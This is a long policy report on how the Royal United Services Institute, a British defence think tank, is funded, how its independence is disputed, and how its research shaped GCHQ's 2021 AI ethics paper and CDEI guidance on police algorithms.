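# The Royal United Services Institute's influence on UK policy for AI and national security

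## What RUSI is, who pays for it, and why its independence is disputed

The Royal United Services Institute for Defence and Security Studies (RUSI) is a British think tank that studies defence, security and international affairs. The Duke of Wellington founded it in 1831, and it received a royal charter in 1860. It is a registered charity based at 61 Whitehall, close to the Ministry of Defence. Public bodies have paid for some of its research on artificial intelligence. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, commissioned a RUSI study before publishing its own paper on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, commissioned another on police use of algorithms. It is hard to establish how far such work has changed British policy, partly because RUSI is so close to the people it advises.

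RUSI mainly does research. According to its *Annual Report of the Trustees*, in the year to March 2025 it employed 118 people (66 of them researchers), issued more than 100 publications and held more than 100 events, including an annual lecture by the Chief of the Defence Staff. It also runs courses for diplomats, civil servants and military officers, and gives senior government officials regular briefings and "private publications" that outsiders cannot read.

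### Where the money comes from

RUSI's gross income in that year was £16,616,542, down 11% on the year before. Nearly three quarters of it came from research.

| Source of income, year to March 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | £12,326,960 | 74% |
| Donations, grants and gifts | £1,629,432 | 10% |
| Membership subscriptions | £1,576,353 | 9% |
| Trading (functions and conferences) | £830,039 | 5% |
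| Publications | £162,665 | 1% |
| Conferences and events | £85,754 | 1% |

Governments supplied about 13% of RUSI's income in the year to March 2024. The Charity Commission's register entry, *The Royal United Services Institute for Defence and Security Studies*, lists £1,572,155 from 20 government contracts and £806,272 from six government grants, out of a total income of £18.7 million. Over the five years to March 2024, the government share ranged from about 4% to about 15%.

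RUSI states that it receives "no core government funding", and its government contracts do not contradict this. Core funding supports an organisation as a whole, whereas a contract pays for a particular piece of work and ends when the work does. Consolidate's *The Royal United Services Institute for Defence and Security Studies*, an entry in a database of public contracts, lists some examples. The Ministry of Defence agreed to pay £424,800 in July 2023 for "research and analytical support", and awarded RUSI another £410,500 in May 2025 for research for the Army. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport paid £41,373 for research on predictive policing, the use of data and algorithms to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it.

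Core and project money are not neatly separated, though, because research projects together pay for much of RUSI's premises and administration. In 2024–25 RUSI charged almost three quarters of its shared costs, such as premises, finance and administration, to its research. This came to £1,976,220, which research income covered with about £316,000 to spare. When research income fell by £2.2 million that year, as long projects ended and one research group left to set up on its own, the headcount fell from 132 to 118. RUSI's trustees see a risk that a weak economy will leave funders less able to commission research, and they plan to reduce the share of income that comes from research.

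RUSI publishes the names of its funders. Declassified UK, an investigative outlet critical of British foreign policy, reported the ranges of their contributions for 2020–21, the financial year in which GCHQ published its AI paper. The European Commission was the largest funder. The US State Department was second, giving between £500,000 and £999,000, and the Foreign Office, the British Army and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems each gave up to £500,000. The Ministry of Defence, the Royal Navy, Lockheed Martin, Airbus, Babcock, Leonardo, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon gave smaller sums. The order may well have changed since.

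Technology companies are easier to find among the organisations that pay to be members. As of April 2026, RUSI's *Standard Membership* page lists Palantir, the American data-analysis company, Amazon Web Services, and Adarga, a British maker of AI software for defence, in a tier that costs £5,950 a year before tax. BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin belong to the top group, where platinum membership costs £18,900. The same group includes the Home Office's Homeland Security Group, a Ministry of Defence unit and the House of Commons Defence Committee, whose job is to scrutinise that ministry. RUSI leaves some military and civil service members off the public list for security reasons. These fees make little difference to a body with an income of £16.6 million. Members get briefings, private roundtables and introductions to researchers, so the list is better evidence that they are close to RUSI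 than that RUSI depends on their money.

### The critics' case

Several separate claims make up the case against RUSI's independence, and it is possible to accept some without the others.

The plainest objection to RUSI's independence is about money. Declassified UK argues that RUSI's commentary sometimes serves the arms companies that help to fund it. It cites an article in which the RUSI researcher Jack Watling called for NATO to send Ukraine more armoured vehicles, and a 2022 conference on combat aircraft, which Lockheed Martin sponsored and RUSI advertised with a message about the need for air forces to adapt. These examples show that RUSI's advice aligned with its funders' interests, but not that the funding produced the advice. Many people without arms-company funding also wanted armoured vehicles for Ukraine. Declassified UK gives no instance of a funder altering a RUSI finding.

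Half of the fourteen trustees in RUSI's 2024–25 accounts have held senior posts in government, intelligence or the armed forces. The chair, Sir David Lidington, is a former foreign minister, and his deputy, Lord Ricketts, is a former national security adviser. The others are two former home secretaries (Amber Rudd and Jack Straw), a former chief of MI6 (Sir Alex Younger) and former heads of the armed forces and the Royal Navy. David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA, is a senior vice-president of RUSI, and Sir Jeremy Fleming gave its annual security lecture while he was head of GCHQ. Trustees are unpaid and do not write the research, but they appoint the director-general, and RUSI says they oversee its independence. Former ministers and officials are therefore in charge of keeping RUSI at a distance from government. Their contacts are presumably also one reason why officials listen to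 RUSI.

Finally, critics argue that RUSI's researchers see the world much as Whitehall does, a criticism that does not depend on RUSI taking government money or hiring former officials. Declassified UK says the researchers consistently assume in their writing that Britain and the United States act benignly abroad. In the Morning Star newspaper article *Why British foreign policy think tanks defend the status quo*, Ian Sinclair cites a 2015 survey by the academic David Wearing of eleven pieces that RUSI researchers had written for the BBC's website. In one of them, on the bombing of Iraq, the researcher called the British armed forces "we" or "our" three times. Sinclair also quotes the historian Mark Curtis, a co-founder of Declassified UK, who calls RUSI and its peers "part of the Establishment".

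This evidence is weak. The critics overlap, and eleven articles from more than a decade ago are a small sample. Declassified UK concedes that RUSI's website carries some criticism of British policy, for instance on Rwanda and Afghanistan, though usually from outside contributors. Yet this claim matters more for policy advice than the others, because a researcher who shares a government's starting assumptions will tend to recommend things the government can accept, even without pressure.

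Declassified UK also found 336 UK press articles over two years that cited RUSI, 106 of them in the Guardian or the Observer, and could find none that mentioned RUSI's funders. That is a fair criticism of journalists, who mostly described RUSI only as a "think tank". It is weak evidence about policy, because officials who commission RUSI's work know who is paying, and the articles mainly quoted RUSI staff on the war in Ukraine and on military policy, not on AI.

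### Evidence from nuclear weapons policy

More systematic evidence on funding comes from a study of nuclear weapons policy, not AI. "No Such Thing as a Free Donation?", by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris, was published in *International Relations* in December 2022. It covers 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security, including RUSI, according to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND). It starts from a hypothesis by the scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka that institutions which support the existing nuclear order get money and political backing while dissenters go without. Egeland and Pelopidas looked at who funded each think tank, then interviewed analysts and grant managers.

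All 45 acknowledged funding from nuclear weapons contractors, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas's summary of their study, describes how such money can affect the work. Outright censorship was rare, though one analyst told them of a whole project that ended after a major funder intervened. Most of the analysts they interviewed admitted to censoring themselves. A grant manager quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) explained why: recipients know that they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal". Egeland and Pelopidas consider funders' most important effect to be their earlier choice of which institutes and questions to support, and one interviewee thought that funders who decide the questions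 don't need to supply the answers.

Readers cannot tell from the testimony what happens at RUSI, including in its work on AI, because the summaries quote interviewees without naming their employers. Every think tank in the sample took money of this kind, so there is no unfunded group for comparison. Most of them do not disclose exact sums, and Egeland and Pelopidas accept that for some the money is a small part of the budget. Their journal article ends by urging readers to treat think tanks that take large donations from vested interests as "communications or public relations operations". They are gentler in the summary, where they write that they value and rely on the work of many of these institutions, and that close relations with governments or companies may sometimes help the analysis.

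RUSI does take government money in the field of nuclear deterrence. The Ministry of Defence's award notice *DNO462-Nuclear Deterrence Fund* (2025) names RUSI in its description of the contract. The point about who chooses the questions is the one that applies most easily to AI, because a public body that commissions a study has set or agreed its subject before the research begins.

### RUSI's reply

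RUSI answers that it draws on many sources of money and lets none of them dictate results. Its *Funding* statement says that RUSI "sets its own agenda, chooses its own research topics" and turns down money incompatible with its independence. The statement adds that RUSI has no corporate view, so its researchers' opinions are theirs alone. RUSI's *Ethics Statement* repeats most of this almost word for word.

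RUSI's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* describes links with government departments, industry and others as "essential to the Institute's purpose". Staff must report conflicts in writing. The policy's examples of a possible conflict include any attempt to restrict the timing or content of a publication, with exceptions for privacy and commercial secrets. The human resources team keeps the declarations confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the rules work in practice.

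RUSI is more candid about funders' influence in its research ethics policy than on its funding page. In an earlier version of the policy, it called it "acceptable for research funders to exert influence over what is researched", so long as they did not shape or censor the findings. In the revised version, RUSI acknowledges that funders "shape the broader research landscape" through the objectives they attach to their money, but forbids them to influence the integrity of particular projects or outputs. Both versions are hard to reconcile with the claim that RUSI chooses its own topics. RUSI can cite these documents to defend itself against the charge of censorship, but in them it largely concedes that funders help set its research agenda, which was what worried Egeland and Pelopidas most.

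In 2026 RUSI began researching the same problem itself. Its Centre for Finance and Security launched Influence Conduits in UK Politics and Policy, a project on how think tanks and similar bodies can turn opaque and foreign money into undue influence. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust is funding it, and a report is due in 2027. RUSI's announcement cited the Rycroft Review, a recent inquiry into foreign financial interference in British politics, which recognised the legitimate role of think tanks but warned of a "real risk" that they could become "conduits" for such interference. Eliza Lockhart, who leads the project, describes a form of influence that works by buying "credibility, access and agenda-setting power", much as RUSI's own critics would.

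RUSI's researchers favour openness as the remedy. *The Emerging US Influence Threat to British Democracy*, a RUSI commentary on American support for think tanks, accepts that states and companies may promote their interests abroad, but objects to foreign money entering domestic politics without disclosure or oversight. A think tank that names its American and European funders does well by that standard, but disclosure does not change how its research questions are chosen.

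### How to judge influence

RUSI's trustees wrote in their *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2024) that its experts "are helping to shape policy and legislation" in the UK and abroad. Four questions help to test that kind of claim for RUSI's AI work. Who paid for the research? Did a public body cite it in a document of its own? Did that body adopt a recommendation, concept or form of words from it into policy? Did practice change, so that an analyst or a police officer did the job differently afterwards? The answer to one question does not settle the next, because a department can pay for a report and shelve it, or cite a study in support of something it had already decided.

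Claims of influence most often go beyond the evidence when they concern whether the government adopted a recommendation. RUSI's *Annual Report 2023-2024* says that Labour committed to the core recommendations of a RUSI paper within six months of forming a government, and that the Trinity House Agreement, a defence pact between Britain and Germany, followed in October 2024. This sequence has several possible explanations. Ministers may have read the paper and acted on it. They may have already settled on the policy, and RUSI's researchers may have picked it up from them. Or both may have taken it from a discussion that defence specialists had been having for years.

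Commissioned research makes the problem worse. Clients often ask about something they are already inclined to do, and if the researchers interview a client's own officials, some of the recommendations may have come from those officials. Better evidence of influence would be an official document that credits RUSI with the specific point, distinctive wording that first appeared in RUSI's work, or testimony from someone who changed course after reading it. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, could for example confirm or deny RUSI's claim that its research on cyber insurance "directly informed" the centre's guidance.

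Mistakes are possible in the other direction too. RUSI briefs officials in private, so its advice may have shaped policies that never mention it.

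## GCHQ's 2021 paper on the ethics of AI

On 25 February 2021, GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper on how it intends to use AI and keep that use ethical. The paper twice cites an earlier RUSI study, which GCHQ had paid for, and repeats some of its wording. The connection between the two texts is therefore easy to trace, but it is harder to tell who originated the ideas they share, because GCHQ officials had published many of them before RUSI reported.

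### From a talk at RUSI to a commission

On 21 January 2019, Paul Killworth, GCHQ's deputy director for strategic policy, gave an on-the-record talk about AI at RUSI. Alexander Babuta, then a RUSI research fellow, described it in RUSI's *A New Generation of Intelligence*. Killworth told the audience that GCHQ would have to adopt new techniques or "become irrelevant". He also wanted a public debate about AI, because he had concluded from Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance that there would be no trust without one, and that without trust GCHQ would not get the legal powers it needed. Babuta's article contains two arguments that he and his co-authors used again a year later: that intelligence agencies have an "obligation to innovate", and that AI could protect privacy because human analysts would look at less personal data.

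That October, Killworth and his colleague Jo Cavan set out the agency's position in *GCHQ embraces AI, but not as a black box* (Cavan and Killworth, 2019), written for about:intel's *Discussion Prompt* on whether AI would solve intelligence agencies' "information overload". They expected GCHQ to restrict its use of "black boxes", systems whose reasoning people cannot inspect. In a footnote, they disclosed that GCHQ was sponsoring the second phase of a RUSI project, in collaboration with the CDEI, to develop "principles and guidelines" for national security. GCHQ therefore expected the project to produce guidelines before RUSI had reported that the agencies needed any.

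RUSI said the commission was meant to give government "an independent evidence base" for future policy, and that funders had no influence on the findings. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, in April 2020. Marion Oswald was a legal academic at Northumbria University and an associate fellow of RUSI, and Ardi Janjeva was a RUSI research analyst.

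### What RUSI reported

Babuta and colleagues relied mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people from across the national security community. They also consulted police forces, companies, academics, lawyers and civil society groups. They did not say how many people they spoke to, and often could not give a source for a finding. After consulting their "project partners", they omitted or "sanitised" some sensitive content. They said this had not affected their overall findings, but outsiders cannot check this.

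RUSI's 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security: Policy Considerations* identified three main uses for AI in the intelligence agencies. It could take over routine administration, including some checks that staff had complied with the law. It could defend computer networks by spotting abnormal activity and responding faster than a person can. It could also help intelligence analysts by transcribing and translating intercepted speech, filtering data collected in bulk, and drawing out information about particular people.

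The authors judged it "neither feasible nor desirable" to build AI systems that predict what an individual will do, for instance to assess whether someone is likely to commit a terrorist attack. Terrorist violence is too rare to provide much data for a statistical model, and past attackers have had no consistent profile. A model might also disregard the most important facts of a case because they had not been significant in earlier ones. The authors instead recommended "augmented intelligence", in which AI gathers and flags information for a human analyst, who makes the decision.

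Babuta and colleagues concluded that nobody should assume automated processing of personal data intrudes less on privacy than human review. Supporters of AI say it intrudes less because fewer items reach a human analyst. Babuta and colleagues cited European Court of Human Rights case law in response, under which a state can interfere with the right to private life merely by collecting, storing and filtering data. AI might also turn up material that would otherwise have gone unexamined, and a faulty analysis might lead officials to act against the wrong person. Several connected systems could intrude far more than each would alone.

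Because of these worries, the paper called on agencies to reassess whether the intrusion was necessary and proportionate whenever they applied AI to data they already held. The procedures for authorising surveillance focus more on the collection of data than on its later use. Under the UK Supreme Court's test, the reassessment means asking whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

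Their proposals for regulation were modest. They asked for new guidance specific to national security, within the existing oversight regime, but not for a new law or regulator. They warned that "excessive layers of oversight" could stifle innovation, but wanted the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, to have the resources and technical expertise to follow what the agencies were doing with AI. They also suggested that IPCO bring in outside experts for confidential discussions.

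### What GCHQ took up

GCHQ wrote in the paper that it had funded RUSI's "major independent review" and that it took the findings into account when designing and using AI systems. Two of the paper's 24 endnotes cite the review.

In note 7, GCHQ credits RUSI with a definition of AI as technology that "enables machines to perform highly complex tasks effectively". RUSI had quoted those words from Paul Martin's book *The Rules of Security* (2019) and credited him. GCHQ's note suggests little more than that its drafters had access to RUSI's report.

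Note 24 matters more, because it supports a passage on augmented intelligence. GCHQ expected its approach to resemble the model "advocated by a range of research partners, including RUSI", and listed augmented intelligence among the seven key insights at the front of its paper. GCHQ had adopted a concept that RUSI advocated but did not invent. Babuta and colleagues quoted Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police, who had used the term in a lecture at RUSI two months earlier. They took much of their case for augmented intelligence from an article by the privacy team at Palantir, which sells software to analysts and is now a corporate member of RUSI. GCHQ's readers would not learn from note 24 that Palantir had advocated the idea.

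The passage in GCHQ's paper that most closely matches the wording of Babuta and colleagues has no footnote. They thought it essential to design AI tools so that "non-technically skilled users can interpret key technical information", and gave as examples how uncertain a calculation is and how large its margins of error are. GCHQ used the same words about users and technical information, with "the margins of error and levels of uncertainty" as its examples.

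GCHQ's passage on transparency and accountability has the same title as RUSI's and makes several of the same points in the same order. Both begin with how much others have written on the subject, then explain that people may be unable to tell which factors a deep-learning system took into account, which makes decisions harder to account for. After the sentence on margins of error, both advise analysts to treat the system's output as one piece of evidence among several. GCHQ's privacy section also contains RUSI's phrase "cumulative intrusion risk", which GCHQ attributes only to "some" who fear it. These parallels are better evidence of RUSI's influence than the two citations, because they suggest that GCHQ's drafters worked from the RUSI text.

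The foundations of GCHQ's ethics policy came from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, rather than RUSI. In the paper, GCHQ promised an "AI Ethical Code of Practice" for its software developers and said the Turing's work was shaping it. The Turing had published a guide to AI ethics for the whole public sector in 2019, which RUSI itself had named as among the most relevant to the UK public sector. GCHQ described RUSI's research as evidence to "further inform our thinking" where national security raised special problems. RUSI had also suggested ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police algorithms, as a possible starting point for national security guidance, but GCHQ did not mention it.

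### What GCHQ softened or left out

GCHQ weakened RUSI's finding on predicting individuals' behaviour. It shared the "concerns voiced by many external experts" about such predictions, but wrote that AI could "learn to identify valuable behavioural indicators". RUSI's authors had objected to the prediction itself, whereas GCHQ objected only to letting the software act on it, because the software was "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted to make independent decisions". The word "yet" implies that this limit is temporary. Better software might meet GCHQ's condition, but terrorist attacks would still be too rare to learn from, and RUSI's authors had called such systems undesirable as well as unworkable.

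GCHQ reported "a range of views" on machine intrusion, with some people fearing a chilling effect on privacy and others expecting AI to reduce intrusion. It left out the European case law on automated processing and RUSI's warning against assuming that machines intrude less. But it committed to assessing necessity and proportionality both when it uses operational data to train AI and when it applies AI to such data. This is close to what Babuta and colleagues had asked for, but GCHQ presented it as something it already did. They too had noted that GCHQ analysts must justify each search of bulk data.

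The paper also omits RUSI's proposals for IPCO. GCHQ described IPCO as one of four bodies that hold it to account, and said that the office audits GCHQ's privacy assessments. GCHQ mentioned that a panel of technology experts supports IPCO, but did not discuss whether the office had enough resources to examine AI. This omission is easier to excuse because GCHQ does not set its overseers' budgets.

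GCHQ's paper also did not address whether keeping a trained model legally amounts to keeping the personal data used to train it. It said that training data is in a sense "baked in" to a model, but went no further. In their RUSI report, Babuta and colleagues described attacks that can partly reconstruct a model's training data or reveal whether a particular person's records were in it. Some legal scholars therefore think that keeping a model may count as keeping the data. Others disagree, and Babuta and colleagues doubted that the risk was great inside a secure agency, but they pointed out that the answer would affect how long agencies could keep models and how they should handle them.

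### How much was GCHQ's own thinking

A sceptic could argue that GCHQ paid RUSI to repeat the agency's own views as if they were independent, and there is considerable evidence for this. In 2019 Cavan and Killworth had already written that people should continue to make decisions and value judgements while AI handled narrow, well-defined problems. They had also warned that AI performs badly where context is essential or the past is a poor guide to the future, and had called for strong oversight. RUSI quoted both their article and a talk by Killworth. It also interviewed people from across the UK's intelligence community, which includes GCHQ, but did not name them.

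GCHQ's 2021 paper also repeats several sentences from the agency's own about:intel article almost word for word, including one about tasks so time-consuming for people "that they would otherwise be impossible to achieve". These passages do not draw on RUSI's work.

The objection does not apply to all of RUSI's report, because some of its findings were awkward for the government. In a 2019 court case brought by the campaign group Liberty, the government had argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion into privacy until someone selected data for examination. RUSI's report, which GCHQ funded, cited European case law to the contrary. The finding on prediction was also inconvenient, though more for MI5 and the police than for GCHQ. After the terrorist attacks of 2017, MI5 and the police had decided to use data more to detect worrying behaviour. Lord Anderson reviewed their progress in 2019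 and concluded that behavioural analytics was "here to stay".

RUSI softened some of this itself, following an account of IPCO's criticism of MI5 for "unlawful" handling of data with IPCO's later praise for MI5's response. It also considered a fairly narrow range of risks. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023), a later review of the academic literature, listed authoritarianism alongside intrusion, accountability and bias. Neither RUSI nor GCHQ gave authoritarianism its own heading.

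The circularity objection is therefore stronger against RUSI's influence than against its research. The report had independent content, but GCHQ mostly adopted the parts that agreed with what its officials already thought, and diluted or dropped the awkward ones. RUSI's most likely addition was the requirement about margins of error, though even that could have come from a GCHQ employee in a confidential interview.

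GCHQ could still gain from having an outside body reach similar conclusions, though the trade magazine ITPro attributed RUSI's study to GCHQ in its headline, *UK spies need AI to counter cyber threats, says GCHQ report*. The researchers also gained from GCHQ's citation of their work. Northumbria University, Oswald's employer, recorded it as an impact on "public policy, law and services" in a research database entry titled *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'*.

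### The authors' later work

Babuta left RUSI in February 2021, the month GCHQ's paper came out. According to RUSI's *Alexander Babuta* page, he became AI futures lead at the CDEI, RUSI's collaborator on the GCHQ project. By April 2024 he was director of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Turing, and Internet Policy Review's *Alexander Babuta* page lists him as the Turing's director of national security and policy. Oswald also became a senior research associate at CETaS, according to techUK's *Assurance of third party AI systems for national security*, and Janjeva wrote for the centre. GCHQ had supported the Turing's creation in 2015 and was one of its strategic partners. The moves are unsurprising, since people with this expertise have few places to work, but they meant that much of the outside advice on AI and intelligence came from a small group.

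Two of the three RUSI authors returned to machine intrusion at CETaS. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, turned RUSI's concerns into a list of questions for officials judging whether an automated analysis is proportionate. The questions cover datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and time and resources. The authors based them on legal research and on interviews and focus groups with only 14 people, most of them with experience in government or law enforcement. Like RUSI, they also recommended that agencies monitor the cumulative intrusion of connected systems.

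Their co-author Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, is a link to the oversight body, IPCO, which names her as chair of its Technology Advisory Panel. In spring 2025 IPCO published a similar aid, written by the panel, for judging the proportionality of AI (IPCO 2025). It takes officials through the life of a system, from the decision to use AI to what happens to the results, with questions on the sensitivity of the data and on human inspection. IPCO intends it to support the legal test of proportionality, not to replace it. RUSI's work may have had more practical effect through this aid than through GCHQ's paper. However, the thinking did not start at RUSI, which quoted the panel's 2018 warning that agencies must keep reassessing intrusion as their methods of analysis change.

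GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for ministers, commissioned CETaS to study how analysts should tell senior decision-makers about conclusions that rest partly on AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with officials and an exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-based intelligence in an invented scenario. Babuta was one of its four authors. The participants trusted AI more to detect events than to explain their causes, and wanted other intelligence to confirm what it found. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

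The report by Hughes and colleagues shows how a body of research can come to support itself. It cited RUSI's report and GCHQ's 2021 paper in the same footnote as evidence that AI is crucial to intelligence analysis. It then quoted RUSI's "independent review" on the benefits of AI, without mentioning there that GCHQ had commissioned it. The government also called the new report independent in its April 2024 announcement, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. By then, GCHQ had paid for one study, written a paper that drew on it, and helped to commission a second study that cited both.

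### Whether GCHQ put its code into practice

GCHQ described its code as an internal policy for software developers, with guidance on how to meet its standards. It also promised training for staff at all levels and a way to refer novel or difficult uses of AI upwards for review. It did not promise to publish the code, so a lack of public evidence for the code does not mean that GCHQ abandoned it.

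There is little public evidence to 2026 about GCHQ's code. Hughes and colleagues came closest to confirming it when they wrote that the UK intelligence community had "existing detailed policies for the use of AI", but they did not name the code or describe how anyone applied it. They also reported that the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems and no process for accrediting them, and they recommended creating one.

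They also recommended standard terms for explaining the limitations of AI to decision-makers. RUSI had proposed standard terms in 2020 for telling users about a system's error rates. GCHQ's promise about margins of error also concerned people who use AI systems directly, rather than the ministers and officials who read the results. Four years after RUSI's report, the intelligence assessment community still had no common vocabulary for the uncertainty that AI introduces.

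IPCO has given AI more attention, as RUSI's researchers hoped. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reported that Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, chaired a discussion of public attitudes to human and machine intrusion that coincided with a CETaS event in 2025. But in IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report*, he complained of a growing number of applications and "constrained resources", and said that overseeing AI demanded "greater technical expertise".

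## Guidance on police use of algorithms

Police forces in England and Wales were using algorithms to predict where crime would happen and who might reoffend before national guidance existed. In 2019 the CDEI commissioned RUSI to study how bias might enter these tools. RUSI announced that the CDEI and the police would use the findings to write a code of practice for trials of predictive technology. The CDEI had therefore decided to write national guidance before RUSI's researchers began their interviews.

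Babuta and Oswald, who also worked on the GCHQ study, carried out the research. There is a fuller public record of policing than of intelligence work, so it is easier to follow what happened to their recommendations.

### What RUSI found

*Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (September 2019), by Babuta and Oswald, drew on interviews with 13 people from law enforcement and five academics and legal experts. It also drew on two roundtables, one with 16 people from companies that sell technology to the police and one with 27 people from police forces, civil society, government and universities. RUSI's second paper, *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales*, put the total number of participants at 69 by February 2020. Interviews and roundtables can show what worries officers and experts, but they cannot measure how often a tool discriminates.

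The first paper focused on software that predicts where crime will happen and software that scores individuals. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool, for example, sorted offenders by how likely they were to commit a violent or non-violent offence in the next two years. Officers used the result to help decide who could join a scheme that kept offenders out of court. In Avon and Somerset, neighbourhood officers could look up a risk profile for every registered offender on their phones, and the software recalculated the profiles daily.

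Babuta and Oswald defined bias broadly to include discrimination that breaks equality law, unjustified disadvantage to a new group that the software creates, and any skewing of a decision, such as when an officer has in practice already made up their mind.

On this definition, bias can arise before anyone writes any code. Police budgets had shrunk since 2010 while government set aside money for "digital transformation", which gave forces a reason to prefer digital solutions. The data may be biased too. One officer told the researchers that young black men were more likely to be stopped and searched "purely" because of human bias, which then entered the records. Software trained on those records may send officers back to the same streets, where they record more crime, so that it predicts future policing instead of future crime. Removing race from the data does not solve this, because a postcode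 can stand in for race. People who often use public services also leave more records, so they may look riskier. Once the tool is in use, officers may defer to its scores too readily, or take a "low-risk" label to mean that somebody needs no help.

The evidence that the tools worked was mixed. Babuta and Oswald cited field trials in which mapping software was about twice as likely as police analysts to predict where crime would occur. They found much less evidence for individual risk scores. A tool can be accurate about a group and still be wrong about many of the people in it. When police judge somebody dangerous, they usually intervene, so nobody can know what that person would otherwise have done.

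In the second paper, Babuta and Oswald reported widespread concern within law enforcement about the lack of official national guidance. They found too little evidence to say how far police algorithms in England and Wales were racially biased in practice, according to Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics* (2020). They also could not say whether American findings of racial bias applied in Britain. They addressed most of their main recommendations to specific bodies.

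| RUSI's recommendation, February 2020 | Who was to carry it out |
|---|---|
| Complete an "integrated impact assessment" before any new analytics project | Police forces |
| Produce nationally approved guidelines | National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) and Home Office, with the College of Policing |
| Inspect whether forces comply with them | The police inspectorate (HMICFRS) |
| Set up a national coordinating group to catalogue the algorithms that inform operational decisions | NPCC and the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners |
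| Consider regional digital ethics committees, since one per force might cost too much | Forces and police and crime commissioners |
| Set up an outside reference group with expertise in data protection and equality | HMICFRS |

The guidelines were to set out standard processes for testing and evaluating a tool, not detailed rules for each technology. Ian Dyson, who led on information management for the NPCC, welcomed the report and said police chiefs would work with government and regulators "to consider their recommendations".

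### The integrated impact assessment

One of these recommendations is easy to trace through official documents. RUSI wanted each force, before starting a project, to assess data protection, human rights, the risk of discrimination, accuracy and operational effectiveness together to establish whether it had a clear justification for using the tool.

The CDEI took this up in its November 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, which advised forces to conduct an integrated impact assessment and referred them to the RUSI report for details. This is better evidence of influence than anything in GCHQ's paper, because an official body adopted a specific proposal and credited RUSI with it. But the CDEI asked for the assessment before a force invested in software "as a full operational capability", so a trial could go ahead without one.

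In October 2021 the CDEI's *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics* moved the assessment back to the design stage, before anyone builds a prototype. The assessment covers data protection, equality, human rights and effects on the community. RUSI had also included accuracy and effectiveness, but the CDEI made these separate questions for the project team to answer at each stage. The CDEI no longer mentioned RUSI, and it left forces and their own oversight bodies to make sure that the assessments happened.

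The CDEI was vaguer than RUSI about who should run the national system. RUSI had proposed specific roles for the NPCC, the Home Office and the inspectorate. In its 2020 review, the CDEI recommended that the Home Office "define clear roles and responsibilities" for national policing bodies, and meanwhile support the guidance that the NPCC was already developing. RUSI says in *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing* that its project "informed" the CDEI's review, and the review supports this claim.

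### What became of the code

The CDEI had planned to circulate a draft code alongside RUSI's first paper in September 2019. When the paper came out, Babuta and Oswald described the draft as still "due to be published", and the CDEI wrote that it was working on "draft guidance". In February 2020, the CDEI's *What next for police technology and ethics?* called it an "Ethics Framework" that could feed into national guidelines. That November, the CDEI said it had tested the draft framework with a small group of police, academics and civil society organisations.

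The 2021 guidance appears to be the end of this process, since the CDEI built it around the same project cycle as the draft framework. The cycle runs from identifying a problem through design, development and testing to deployment, and the guidance lists questions for a force to answer before moving to each new stage. The CDEI had planned its code for trials of predictive tools, but the guidance covers much more, including biometrics and digital forensics, which RUSI had left out of its study. Forces are not required to follow the guidance. In 2020 the CDEI had supported RUSI's idea that inspectors should eventually look at how forces use data analytics. In the guidance, it named the inspectorate as a likely reader and as a body that forces could consult about projects too sensitive to disclose.

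The CDEI's guidance still draws partly on RUSI's work. One footnote lists seven areas of law that apply to police analytics. Babuta and Oswald listed the same seven in 2019, in the same order and largely in the same words, including "the duties of the police within the common law". Their paper also called for a standard process from design to monitoring, although the CDEI attributed its version to the government's manual for digital projects. Babuta may have been the link, as he left RUSI for the CDEI in 2021.

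### ALGO-CARE and the question of credit

The CDEI did give credit to the ALGO-CARE checklist. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *ALGOCARE*, turned principles of public law and human rights into questions for a force to ask before it uses an algorithm. The name is made up of the initials of eight headings:

- **Advisory:** does an officer still make the decision?
- **Lawful:** what policing purpose justifies the tool, and is the intrusion on privacy proportionate to it?
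- **Granularity:** are the data and results detailed enough to avoid lumping people together?
- **Ownership:** can the force inspect and amend software that it bought from a company?
- **Challenge:** how do people find out that the police used the tool on them, and who audits it?
- **Accuracy:** can the force keep checking the error rates, and justify them?
- **Responsible:** is the use fair, ethical and in the public interest?
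- **Explainable:** can someone explain how each factor affected the result?

The CDEI reprinted the whole ALGO-CARE checklist in an annex and recommended it to any force considering a machine learning algorithm. It also repeated several of the questions almost word for word in the body of its guidance, including those on who owns the tool and whether an officer keeps discretion. NPCC bodies had already endorsed ALGO-CARE, and a review in September 2021 found it still current.

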